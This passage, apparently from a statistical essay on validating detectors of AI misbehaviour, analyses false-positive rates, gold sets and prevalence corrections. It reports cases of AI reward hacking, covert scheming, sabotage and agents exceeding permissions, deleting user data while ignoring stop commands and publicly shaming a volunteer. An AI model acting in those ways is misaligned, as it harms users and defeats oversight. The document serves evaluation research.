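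Gabor and colleagues warn against assuming that their judges would do as well elsewhere. They think reward hacking is probably much easier to detect in contest problems than in larger code bases with more complex objectives, and cite another benchmark on which judges did substantially worse on real software repositories than on contest problems. They also compare their 1% with the 4.6% that METR found when it evaluated GPT-5 on longer and more varied tasks. They suggest that METR's rate may be higher because its tasks are more complex, or because its instructions didn't separate heuristics from reward hacks. The detectors missed 16.7% of reward hacks in both cases.

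### Benign runs that nobody thought to include

A gold set can lack some kinds of benign run because its builders don't know that those runs cause false positives. In 2026, a group of researchers tested whether AI models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue a goal of their own while appearing to comply. The group gave each model a task and told it either that it was being evaluated or that it was in real use. A rule-based detector then looked for covert violations. OpenAI's o1 appeared to scheme much more when it believed nobody was evaluating it, with a difference of 0.40 between the two rates. This was by far the strongest result in the project.

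The researchers read the transcripts and traced the gap to one family of tasks, in which the agent had to write a ranking to a file that already contained an empty list. Agents often spent their first turn only reading, so the list was still empty when the detector checked it. The detector treated the empty list as an omission of required items and recorded a covert violation. One violation flagged the whole run, and nothing the agent did later could remove the flag.

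Of the 712 affected runs, 676 (95%) were false positives. The detector's false-positive rate was close to 100% for runs in which the agent read a file before writing one. After the researchers corrected the detector, o1's gap fell from 0.40 to zero, and they retracted the finding.

A gold set would have exposed the fault only if it had included a run like this, recorded from a task with an empty starting file. Someone writing benign examples by hand could easily have left one out, whereas a random sample doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right cases. A random sample of *n* benign runs will miss a kind of run that makes up a share *w* of all benign runs with probability (1 − *w*)ⁿ. If 30% of benign runs had started by reading a file, ten random ones would have included at least one 97% of the time. A kind that makes up 1% of benign runs has a 37% chance of being absent from a random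 sample of 100, and it adds one percentage point to the false-positive rate if the detector flags every run of that kind.

People can sometimes predict which kinds of benign item a detector would wrongly flag. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used an automated pipeline to check whether the references in language models' answers existed. Academic indexes do not cover US court cases, so a program that relied on them would have marked real court opinions as fabricated. Naboulsi instead checked legal references against a database of court opinions and recorded those without a match as unverifiable.

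### High agreement on a lopsided set

The same study shows how the balance between benign and misbehaving items can make a weak result look strong. Naboulsi's pipeline searched databases for each reference, then used a language model with web search to re-examine those the search had not confirmed. In the first check, the pipeline's verdicts matched blind human labels for 48 of 50 references (96%), above the 90% threshold Naboulsi had set before collecting the data.

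Of the 50 references in the set, 44 (88%) were real and six were fabricated, so a program that always answered "real" would have got 44 right without checking anything. The pipeline got four more right than that, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.125), so the first check couldn't show that the pipeline was any good at finding fabrications.

Naboulsi then labelled another 150 references, again without seeing the pipeline's verdicts. This sample contained a larger share of fabrications, so Naboulsi weighted the results to correct for that. The pipeline's weighted accuracy was 72%, clearly better than the 55% from always answering "real".

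The errors were concentrated in certain groups of references. When the model labelled a reference fabricated, it was right in 48 of 60 cases (80%, 95% interval 68% to 88%). When it overrode the database search and labelled a reference real, it was right in 43 of 45. Among references that the search had confirmed, which the model never examined, only 12 of 20 were correct. Because of this result, Naboulsi had the model check 6,852 such references.

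The drop from 96% to 72% does not mean the pipeline got worse because, as Naboulsi points out, the two samples came from different collections, and the second check had stricter rules and deliberately included more fabrications. Naboulsi alone labelled both samples. The 12 wrong verdicts out of 60 are a false-discovery share of 20%, not a false-positive rate.

When the items were judged can also matter. Naboulsi's model judged 31,980 references in sequence. It called 37% of the first 16,500 fabricated, but 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of material had hardly changed. For questions about well-known works, the share it confirmed as real fell by 11 percentage points. During the second period, the model more often gave a verdict without recording any checks, but the share of "fabricated" verdicts stayed just as high when it resumed checking.

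Naboulsi couldn't establish the cause. Human labels suggest accuracy may have fallen, from 86% of 71 references in the first period to 73% of 30 in the second, but the difference could be due to chance. If the false-positive rate did rise, a gold set drawn only from the first period would not have shown it.

### What zero false alarms can show

A detector that makes no mistakes on its gold set has a measured false-positive rate of 0%, but its true rate could be higher, especially if the set contains few benign items.

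Suppose the true rate is *p* and the items are independent. The detector passes each benign item correctly with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high true rate would make a clean result unlikely. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. For more than about 30 items, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls this approximation the "rule of three".

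| Benign items, none of them flagged | Upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The upper bound is the highest false-positive rate that the data do not provide strong evidence against. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. With 20 benign items, a detector that flags one harmless transcript in eight would still flag none of them about 7% of the time.

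Very few items are needed to rule out a high rate, but showing that a rate is low takes many more. Carter and Woolson calculate that if none of seven patients has hearing loss, one can conclude with 90% confidence that the treatment's rate of hearing loss is below 31%. In the earlier example of rare misbehaviour, the detector had to flag no more than about one in 1,200 benign transcripts. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 3,600 benign items, with none flagged. METR's 1,014 confirmed benign runs would be too few, even if a detector flagged none of them.

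Planning for zero false alarms is also risky. Suppose a detector's true false-positive rate is 0.05%, and its developer wants to show that the rate is below 0.1%. About 3,000 benign items are enough if the detector flags none of them, but it will flag 1.5 on average and has only a 22% chance of flagging none. With one false alarm, the developer would need about 4,700 items to reach the same bound. For rates this low, it often takes less work to check a sample of the detector's flags and estimate the false-positive rate from the results.

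### When there are a few errors

The same reasoning applies when the detector makes some mistakes. An exact 95% interval excludes any rate so high that there would be less than a 2.5% chance of seeing this few false alarms, and any rate so low that there would be less than a 2.5% chance of seeing this many. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 made one false alarm in about 285 submissions, which gives an interval of 0.01% to 1.9%. GPT-4.1 made none on the same problems, and its interval of 0% to 1.3% overlaps almost completely with GPT-5's. GPT-3.5 Turbo also made one false alarm, although it was one of the weakest judges because it missed four reward hacks. Gabor and colleagues say it is hard to separate the best judges with confidence.

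A common shortcut calculates the 95% interval as the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When there are no false alarms, the calculated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether there are five benign items or five thousand. The shortcut relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that evaluators shouldn't use the shortcut with fewer than a few hundred data points.

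### Perfect agreement on 35 transcripts

The researchers who found the empty-file fault checked another detector much better. To study how models respond when a harmful AI system is about to be deployed, they used a classifier to label each response as covert (secret sabotage), transparent (open objection) or none. They revised the classifier's instructions three times using one set of transcripts, then tested it on 35 others, which a person had labelled without seeing the classifier's labels. The two sets of labels matched on all 35.

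This test meets the conditions about reuse and blind labelling, and its remaining weakness is its small size. Fifteen of the transcripts were covert, nine were transparent and eleven showed no response. The last two groups were the 20 benign items for covert sabotage, and none of them produced a false alarm, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate as high as 14%. Similarly, finding all 15 covert cases is consistent with a true recall as low as 82%.

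The bound is even higher for the hardest kind of benign item, transcripts in which a model openly objects to a harmful plan. These are easier to mistake for sabotage than transcripts in which the model does nothing. With only nine of them, zero false positives is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 28%.

In one condition, the classifier labelled about 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's 60 responses (about seven) as covert and the rest as transparent. A 12% false-positive rate on open objections would produce that result even if Claude had never sabotaged anything, and the 35 transcripts can't rule out such a rate. The rule-based detector also found covert action in about 12% of these runs, which makes it less likely that all seven were errors. The main finding, that Claude responded in every run, usually openly, doesn't depend on these seven.

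The researchers call the perfect score encouraging but do not treat it as proof of perfection. They also note that only one person labelled the transcripts.

### Many runs of the same task

The formula for the upper bound assumes that the benign items are independent. Runs of the same task often aren't, because they share instructions, files and anything else that might confuse a detector. A single empty file caused 676 false alarms in the scheming study.

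Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values expressed by language models, applies it to repeated answers to the same question. For benign runs grouped by task,

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the average number of runs per task. The correlation *ρ* measures how similar the detector's verdicts are within a task. It is 0 if a false alarm on one run says nothing about other runs of the task, and 1 if the detector always flags either all of a task's benign runs or none of them. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent runs.

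Suppose a developer tests a detector on 300 benign runs, 20 for each of 15 tasks, and it flags none. Using the effective number in the formula for the upper bound gives roughly the following results.

| Correlation *ρ* | Design effect | Effective number of runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 45 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 18% |

In the last row, each task counts as one observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which adjust for groups of related items, as a sliding scale between these two extremes.

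Running the same tasks more often helps very little. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective number cannot exceed 50 (15 ÷ 0.3) however many times the developer repeats the 15 tasks, so the bound cannot drop below 5.8%. If the 300 runs came from 150 tasks with two runs each, the effective number would be 231 and the bound about 1.3%.

A developer can't estimate the correlation from a result with no false alarms, because every verdict is the same. Standard software doesn't solve this. *evalci* (2026) describes a library that handles related items by repeatedly resampling whole groups at random and recalculating the result. This is the right approach when there are some errors to resample, but if no group contains a false alarm, every resample gives a rate of 0%. Other methods that adjust for groups tend to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups, which *GYROval*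 cites as a standard minimum.

Whether grouping runs by task matters also depends on the claim. If a developer will use the detector only on those same 15 tasks, in the same proportions, the tasks are the whole population, and 300 random runs of them can count as 300. Similarly, 300 benign runs drawn at random from a month of logs can count as 300 for a claim about that month, even if some share a task. But if the developer chose 15 tasks to represent all the coding work that agents might do, the number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. A developer reporting a clean result should therefore give both numbers, and the safest bound on the false-positive rate counts each task once.

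## What an unknown false-positive rate does to a count of incidents

Many published claims about AI misbehaviour are counts. A detector scans a large collection of records, and the evaluator reports how many incidents it found and whether the number is rising. Each false alarm left at the end of the pipeline adds to the total, and when misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can make up most of the count.

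Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published a count of this kind in *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Most earlier evidence of scheming came from experiments, which critics consider artificial, so the researchers looked for cases that users had posted on X (formerly Twitter) as screenshots or links to shared chats.

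### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside a word suggesting misbehaviour ("sabotage") or alarm ("yikes"). A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, discarded most of the irrelevant ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and images of each remaining post and scored the evidence for scheming from 0 to 9. The researchers counted only posts that scored at least 5, and merged those about the same event.

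| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Passed pre-screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.49% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

The total includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be misaligned or covert but need not be both. In one incident, a Gemini agent edited a settings file to give itself permission to change files it was not supposed to modify. In the only incident with a score of 8, an agent wrote and published a blog post shaming the volunteer who had rejected its code from a software project.

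Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. A post scores 5 if scheming-related behaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake, and 4 if an innocent explanation is still plausible. The total therefore depends heavily on how well Claude separates 4s from 5s.

Merging duplicate posts can raise the share of false alarms. Reports of a famous event are merged into one incident, but a false alarm about an obscure conversation usually remains a separate incident. For example, 112 of the 895 posts describe one event, in which an agent deleted a user's emails and ignored commands to stop. If 90 of the 895 posts (10%) were false alarms and none of them were duplicates, they would make up 13% of the 698 incidents left after merging.

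Some duplicates also seem to remain in the count. The researchers split a group of five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents. They describe two of the posts as reporting the deletion of one database, two as reporting the loss of one codebase, and the fifth as a round-up of destructive actions by several AI agents. This looks like two incidents. Three extra incidents hardly matter in a total of 698, but testing Claude on a gold set would not reveal such errors, because they arise after Claude's scoring.

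### The check on 52 posts

To choose a scoring model, the researchers selected 52 posts. Some contained the behaviours they were looking for, and others came from the search but seemed irrelevant. Two experts scored each post on the same scale as the models. The researchers averaged the two scores, after a discussion if the scores were more than two points apart. Nine models then scored every post three times.

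Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well on these posts as another expert would have. It did best of the nine models, agreeing with the two experts' averaged scores at a weighted kappa of 0.77, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe this as exceeding human agreement, but an average of two scores is less noisy than a single score, so it is easier to agree with. If a third expert agreed with each of the other two at 0.70, that expert would agree with their average at about 0.76. Picking the best of nine models on the same posts also probably inflated Claude's result slightly.

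A kappa of 0.77 can't be converted into a false-positive rate. Weighted kappa penalises an error of one point very little, but the count depends only on whether a post scores at least 5. A model that scored every 4 as a 5 could still have a high kappa, but it would add a false incident for each of those posts. There are probably many posts at 4, since the number of incidents falls steeply as the score rises, from 516 at 5 to 152 at 6 and 29 at 7.

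The paper does not report how many of the 52 posts were benign or how many of those Claude scored 5 or more. Even if all 52 had been benign and Claude had flagged none, the set would be too small to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 5.6%. At that rate, 183,420 benign posts would produce more than 10,000 false flags, over eleven times the number of flags Claude raised.

The 52 posts may also have influenced the prompt. After testing early versions, the researchers added a list of common false positives, such as complaints about political bias, and told the model to score conservatively because its scores had been too high. They do not say whether those tests used the 52 posts.

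When merging duplicates among the 895 flagged posts, the researchers inspected every group of three or more. They also read the highest-scoring incidents and those showing behaviours of special interest. Claude seems to have helped with the duplicate check, because the paper lists it as the software for "manual review". These checks helped find duplicates and good examples, but they don't give an error rate. The paper doesn't report that people independently scored a random sample of the flagged posts.

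Some of the published examples are open to doubt. In one, an agent recommended a design that would keep it in charge of a system, then admitted to a "control bias" when the user confronted it. Language models often agree with a user's accusation, so the confession is weak evidence of a motive. Another example contains no transcript, and such posts should score 0 under the prompt's rules. The researchers believe this incident is real. It would count as a false positive under those rules, but not if the test were whether the incident happened.

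Even a perfect match with expert scores would not prove that the incidents were real, because experts would probably give a convincing fake screenshot a high score too. The researchers acknowledge that some reports may be inauthentic, and suggest contacting the people who posted them when more certainty is needed.

### What the totals show without a gold set

The number of flags limits the false-positive rate, because there can't be more false alarms than flags. Dividing both by the number of posts gives

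false-positive rate ≤ flag rate ÷ benign share

Claude flagged 895 of 183,420 posts, or 0.49%. If nearly all the posts were benign, its false-positive rate on benign posts was at most about 0.49%. Even if one post in ten showed real misbehaviour and Claude missed almost all of it, this upper limit would rise only to 0.54%.

This is a much tighter limit than the 5.6% from 52 error-free posts, and it requires no human labels. But it provides almost no information about precision.

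| False-positive rate | False alarms among the 895 flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 90 | 90% |
| 0.1% | about 180 | 80% |
| 0.25% | about 460 | 49% |
| 0.4% | about 730 | 18% |
| 0.49% | about 895 | 0% |

The last row isn't believable, since some of the incidents are well documented. The other rows all fit the totals, and the 52 posts are far too few to choose between them.

The false-positive rate would have been even lower if the researchers had calculated it for the whole pipeline. The 895 flags are 0.026% of the 3,391,950 posts they collected, so the pipeline's false-positive rate on those posts can't be much higher than that. The rate is low mainly because the search returned millions of irrelevant posts that were easy to reject. Collecting another million posts about cooking would lower it further without removing any false incidents from the count.

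### Could false alarms explain the rise?

The paper's main result is a 4.9-fold increase in detected incidents, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. The number of posts that passed pre-screening rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, from 31,159 to 53,449.

If the false-positive rate stayed constant, false alarms can't explain most of this rise. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month were false, the rate was only 0.21% (65 of 31,159). The same rate in the final month would produce about 112 false incidents, leaving at least 207 real ones. The first month's count could have been a little low by chance, and allowing for that raises the limit on false incidents in the final month to roughly 140.

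If the false-positive rate were constant, the real increase would be steeper than 4.9-fold, because false alarms would have risen only 1.7-fold. If half of the first month's incidents were false, real incidents would have risen from about 32 to about 263, an eightfold increase.

For false alarms to explain the whole rise, the false-positive rate would have to nearly triple, from 0.21% to 0.60%. This could happen if the mix of posts changed. During these five months, companies released several models designed to work as agents, and the open-source agent software OpenClaw appeared. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misunderstood an instruction looks more like it is scheming than a chatbot that gets a date wrong does. Suppose Claude wrongly flags 2% of posts about agents' honest mistakes and 0.1% of other benign posts. If the share of posts about agents' mistakes grew from 6%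 to 26%, the overall false-positive rate would rise by the required amount, and the count would grow nearly fivefold even if there were no real incidents in either month.

This is an extreme case, and a partial version is more likely. Even if the false-positive rate had doubled, at least 96 of the final month's 319 incidents would be real. Fake screenshots may also have become more common as agents became a popular topic. A change of scoring model is unlikely to have raised the false-positive rate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the researchers must have scored the earlier posts after that, presumably with the same instructions.

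The paper's statistical tests do not show that the flags were right. The increase in flagged incidents has a p-value of about 5 in a trillion, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also found that the trend remained after they controlled for the number of scheming-related posts and negative posts about AI. These controls account for the amount of discussion but not for a change in what people were discussing.

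The evidence for a rise in real reports is therefore stronger than the evidence for the total of 698. The rise does not by itself show that AI systems have become more inclined to scheme. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that wider use of agents, or a greater willingness to report problems, could also produce more reports.

### Later counts from the same project

The Centre has continued this monitoring as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice the June total, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes AI models as deceiving users "at record pace".

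The earlier paper counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If the observatory still uses the same method and "more than 300" means only slightly more, July was a return to the March level after a quieter June, not a record. Testing the June-to-July increase as above would require the number of posts that passed pre-screening in each month. If that number also doubled, a constant false-positive rate would double the false alarms too, and the rise would be weak evidence of an increase in real incidents.

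According to Eastern Eye, the observatory believes its figures understate the problem, because they include only incidents that someone noticed and posted about on X. This is very likely true, but a count can miss most real incidents and still consist largely of false alarms.

Other incident trackers use language models in ways less likely to inflate the total. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that sorts reports from the existing AI Incident Database into categories. In a pilot study, MIT compared eight models with expert reviewers. A model that puts an incident in the wrong category can distort that category's count, but it does not add an incident to the database.

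### Correcting the flag rate

An evaluator who knows a detector's error rates can estimate how much misbehaviour there really is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It starts from the fact that every flag is either a correct detection or a false alarm:

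flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The numerator removes the false alarms, and the denominator corrects for misbehaviour the detector missed. The table shows the estimates for a detector that flags 2% of runs.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Recall 70% | Recall 85% | Recall 95% |
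|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a recall of 85%, raising the assumed false-positive rate from 0.5% to 2% reduces the estimate from 1,800 misbehaving runs in 100,000 to none. Even large errors in recall change the estimate much less. If the assumed false-positive rate is above 2%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, as happened with Ravikumar's corrected hallucination rates. A negative result means chance has distorted one of the figures or the assumed error rates are wrong for these runs.

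In the first row, the developer has tuned the detector until it raises no false alarms on the gold set, then uses that false-positive rate of zero in the formula. The formula therefore subtracts no false alarms and only adds missed cases. If the true false-positive rate is 1% and recall is 85%, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, which is further from the true 1.2% than the uncorrected flag rate of 2%.

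The corrected count for the posts on X depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. With a recall of 85%, a rate of 0.1% implies about 840 genuine reports among the 183,420 posts, while 0.4% implies about 190. The researchers' data are consistent with both rates.

Lee and colleagues also show when an uncorrected flag rate is too high and when it is too low. It is too high if the prevalence is below

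false-positive rate ÷ (false-positive rate + miss rate)

where the miss rate is one minus recall. For a detector with a 1% false-positive rate and 85% recall, this threshold is about 6%. Below it, false alarms outnumber missed cases, so raw counts of rare misbehaviour tend to be too high.

### How certain the corrected figure is

The corrected prevalence is uncertain because it comes from three estimates. For large samples, Lee and colleagues give a formula for its variance. Writing *f* for the flag rate, *F* for the false-positive rate, *R* for recall and *π* for prevalence, it is

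variance ≈ [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *π*)² × *F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₀ + *π*² × *R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*R* − *F*)²

Here, *n* is the number of runs the detector processed, *m*₀ is the number of benign gold items and *m*₁ is the number of misbehaving ones. When misbehaviour is rare, *π*² is tiny, so recall contributes little uncertainty. *n* is usually large, which makes the first term small too. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the benign gold items.

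If a detector flags 2% of 100,000 runs, and has a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 85% on a gold set of 1,000 benign and 100 misbehaving items, the estimated prevalence is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.9%. About 96% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate on the benign items. With only 100 benign items, the interval would run from zero to about 3.5%.

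Because the two kinds of gold item contribute so unequally, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few of each, perhaps ten, and using the results to decide how many more of each to label. In this example, the variance given by the formula is smallest with about 23 benign items for each misbehaving one. Gold sets for misbehaviour detectors, such as the reviewed part of MALT, usually contain a much larger share of misbehaviour.

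### Prediction-powered inference

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with a newer method called prediction-powered inference. In the newer method, people label a random sample of the runs, and the evaluator calculates how far the detector's flag rate in that sample exceeds the true share of misbehaviour. The evaluator then subtracts this difference from the flag rate in the other runs to estimate the share of misbehaviour, without estimating recall or the false-positive rate.

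For example, a detector flags 2% of 100,000 runs, and people label another 1,000 chosen at random. They find that 12 of the 1,000 misbehaved. The detector flagged 10 of those 12, along with 10 benign runs. It therefore flagged 2.0% of the sample, while 1.2% actually misbehaved, so it overstated misbehaviour by 0.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 2% flagged in the 100,000 runs gives an estimate that 1.2% of them misbehaved.

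A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the detector's output affects the estimate:

prevalence = share of misbehaviour in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the other runs − flag rate in the labelled sample)

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and is ordinary prediction-powered inference when λ is 1. PPI++ sets λ to the value that gives the smallest variance, which is about 0.5 in this example because about half of the flags are correct.

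The formulas in Chen and colleagues can be used to compare the methods for a detector with 85% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The formulas are approximate here, because a sample of 1,000 runs would contain only about 12 cases of misbehaviour.

| Method, with 1,000 randomly chosen runs labelled | 95% interval around an estimate of 1.2% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 0.67 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 0.67 points |
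| PPI++ | ± 0.51 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 0.79 points |

Ordinary prediction-powered inference is no better here than using the human labels alone, because the detector's false alarms add about as much noise as its correct flags add information. PPI++ gives less weight to the flags and narrows the interval by about a quarter. The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from human labels alone.

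### Bias and interval width in tests

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples and yes-or-no labels from an imperfect judge, PPI++ always has the smallest variance, followed by prediction-powered inference and then Rogan–Gladen. They also ran simulations with 2,000 items, of which people had labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. All the corrections removed most of the bias in the raw figures, but Rogan–Gladen still had considerable bias when there were only about 20 labels. With judges that were right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

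The researchers then used real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and choose the better one. They took 414 to 494 human choices for each of three pairs of models and had two language models judge the same answers. For each pair, they used a random 10% of the human choices to correct each judge's figures, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

Without correction, the judges' figures could be badly wrong. In several cases, the 90% interval around the uncorrected figure never contained the true share. In nearly every case, the corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should, or more often. PPI++ gave the narrowest corrected intervals, at 27 to 30 percentage points. Ordinary prediction-powered intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, with the widest excluding almost no possible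 values.

Rogan–Gladen should do much better with a good misbehaviour detector. It divides by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. That difference was only 0.14 to 0.46 for these judges, and dividing by 0.14 makes any error seven times as large. With 85% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the divisor is 0.84, so errors grow by only a fifth. The simulations covered prevalences from 10% to 90%, so they do not directly test how these methods perform when misbehaviour is rare.

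### Using gold items from somewhere else

The advantage of PPI++ depends on the labelled runs being a random sample of the runs in which the evaluator wants to measure misbehaviour. Most gold sets do not meet this condition. Suppose a gold set has 100 misbehaving and 100 benign runs, and the detector flags 85 of the misbehaving runs and 1 of the benign ones. It flags 86 runs when 100 misbehaved, so it seems to understate misbehaviour by 14 runs in 200, or 7 percentage points. If the detector flags 2% of the runs being evaluated, prediction-powered inference would add those 7 points and estimate a prevalence of 9%, when the true figure is 1.2%.

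Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer with the same gold set because it calculates recall and the false-positive rate separately and doesn't use the set's share of misbehaviour. Lee and colleagues chose it for this reason, despite its wider intervals. They report that it stays unbiased when the labelled and evaluated items come from different distributions, while existing alternatives can become biased.

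The formula shows that this protection works only if recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both collections, though the share of misbehaviour can differ. The blood tests for Lyme disease did not meet this condition, so no correction based on healthy people would have worked for patients with suspected Lyme disease. Chen and colleagues leave changes between the labelled and evaluated items to future research.

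When misbehaviour is rare, a modest difference between the benign items in the gold set and those in the logs can badly distort the corrected estimate. If a detector with 85% recall flags 2% of runs, and its false-positive rate is 0.5% on the gold set but 1.5% in the logs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate based on the gold set is 1.8%, while the true prevalence is 0.6%. Labelling ten times as many gold items from the same source would narrow the interval around 1.8% but would not bring the estimate closer to 0.6%.

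## The audit that would support a false-positive rate

To get closer to the true false-positive rate, an evaluator needs labels for the records that the detector actually processed. In an audit, people label a random sample of those records without knowing the detector's results. The order of the steps matters because an evaluator who has already seen the labels can unintentionally make choices that make the detector look better.

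### Before sampling

The evaluator starts by writing down what counts as misbehaviour, including how to treat borderline cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* shows how much this definition can change the false-positive rate. Graders and detectors both scored transcripts for flaws in the benchmark, from 0 (no evidence) through 1 (potential) and 2 (clear) to 3 (a flaw that affects the result). On the development transcripts, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 detector for leaked answers had a false-positive rate of 5% when scores of 2 or more counted as flaws, and 31% when scores of 1 or more did. An evaluator who chose the cut-off after seeing both figures would be tempted to report the lower one.

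Next, the evaluator should freeze the whole pipeline (model version, prompt, threshold, filters and deduplication) and save the flags from the original run. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so running the detector again would produce a somewhat different set of flags from the one the evaluator wants to make a claim about. In the same study, two runs of a GPT-5.4 detector agreed at a weighted kappa of only 0.74.

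The evaluator then removes gold items, planted cases and any transcripts that developers used as examples in the prompt. The resulting rate applies only to the remaining records, but this limit makes little difference if the evaluator removes a few hundred out of 100,000.

### Sampling and labelling

A program draws one random sample from the flagged records and another from the unflagged ones, and the evaluator notes the size of both groups. People shouldn't pick the records, because they tend to choose interesting ones and nobody can work out afterwards how likely each record was to be picked.

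The evaluator shuffles the two samples together and hides the detector's verdicts, scores and explanations. Two people label every record independently. Where they differ, a third person decides using the transcript and the written definition, still without seeing the detector's reasons. If the third person can't decide, the record stays in the audit as undecided, and the evaluator reports the range of false-positive rates that results from counting undecided records either way.

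After calculating the rates and their intervals, the evaluator can give the labelled records to the developers, who will learn a lot from the false alarms. Once the developers change the detector in response, the evaluator needs a new sample to measure the new version.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector processes 100,000 runs and flags 500. Reviewers label 200 of the flagged runs and find that 80 are benign. They also label 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged runs and find misbehaviour in 2. Each labelled run represents 2.5 runs in the flagged group (500 ÷ 200) and 99.5 runs in the unflagged group (99,500 ÷ 1,000).

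| | Labelled runs | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, misbehaviour | 120 | 2.5 | 300 |
| Flagged, benign | 80 | 2.5 | 200 |
| Unflagged, misbehaviour | 2 | 99.5 | 199 |
| Unflagged, benign | 998 | 99.5 | 99,301 |

The false-positive rate is 200 ÷ (200 + 99,301), or about 0.20%. Recall is 300 ÷ (300 + 199), or about 60%. Without the weights, the false-positive rate would have been 7.4% (80 of 1,078) and recall 98% (120 of 122).

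The two estimates differ greatly in precision. The 95% interval for the share of false flags runs from 33% to 47%, which means between 166 and 236 false alarms among the 500 flags. The false-positive rate is therefore between 0.17% and 0.24%. For the unflagged runs, 2 cases in 1,000 are consistent with a true share from 0.02% to 0.72%, or between about 24 and 717 missed cases. That puts recall anywhere from roughly 30% to 93%. (Each range treats the other sample's estimate as exact.)

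The false-positive rate is precise because every false positive is among the 500 flagged runs, where reviewers have read two in five. The unflagged runs affect only the number of benign runs in the denominator, which is close to 99,500 however many cases the detector missed. When misbehaviour is rare, the calculation reduces to

false-positive rate ≈ flag rate × share of flags that are false

In the example, this is 0.5% × 40% = 0.20%. An evaluator who instead counted flags among random benign runs would need to label about 60,000 of them to get an equally narrow interval.

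Recall is much harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among 99,500 unflagged runs. If reviewers labelled 10,000 of those runs and found 20 missed cases, the range for recall would still be about 49% to 71%. The recall estimate is also very sensitive to labelling mistakes. In the original sample of 1,000, labelling one more run as a missed case would lower the estimate from 60% to 50%, and labelling one fewer would raise it to 75%. Changing one label among the flagged runs would move the false-positive rate by only 0.0025 percentage points.

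### Frozen detectors and weighted samples

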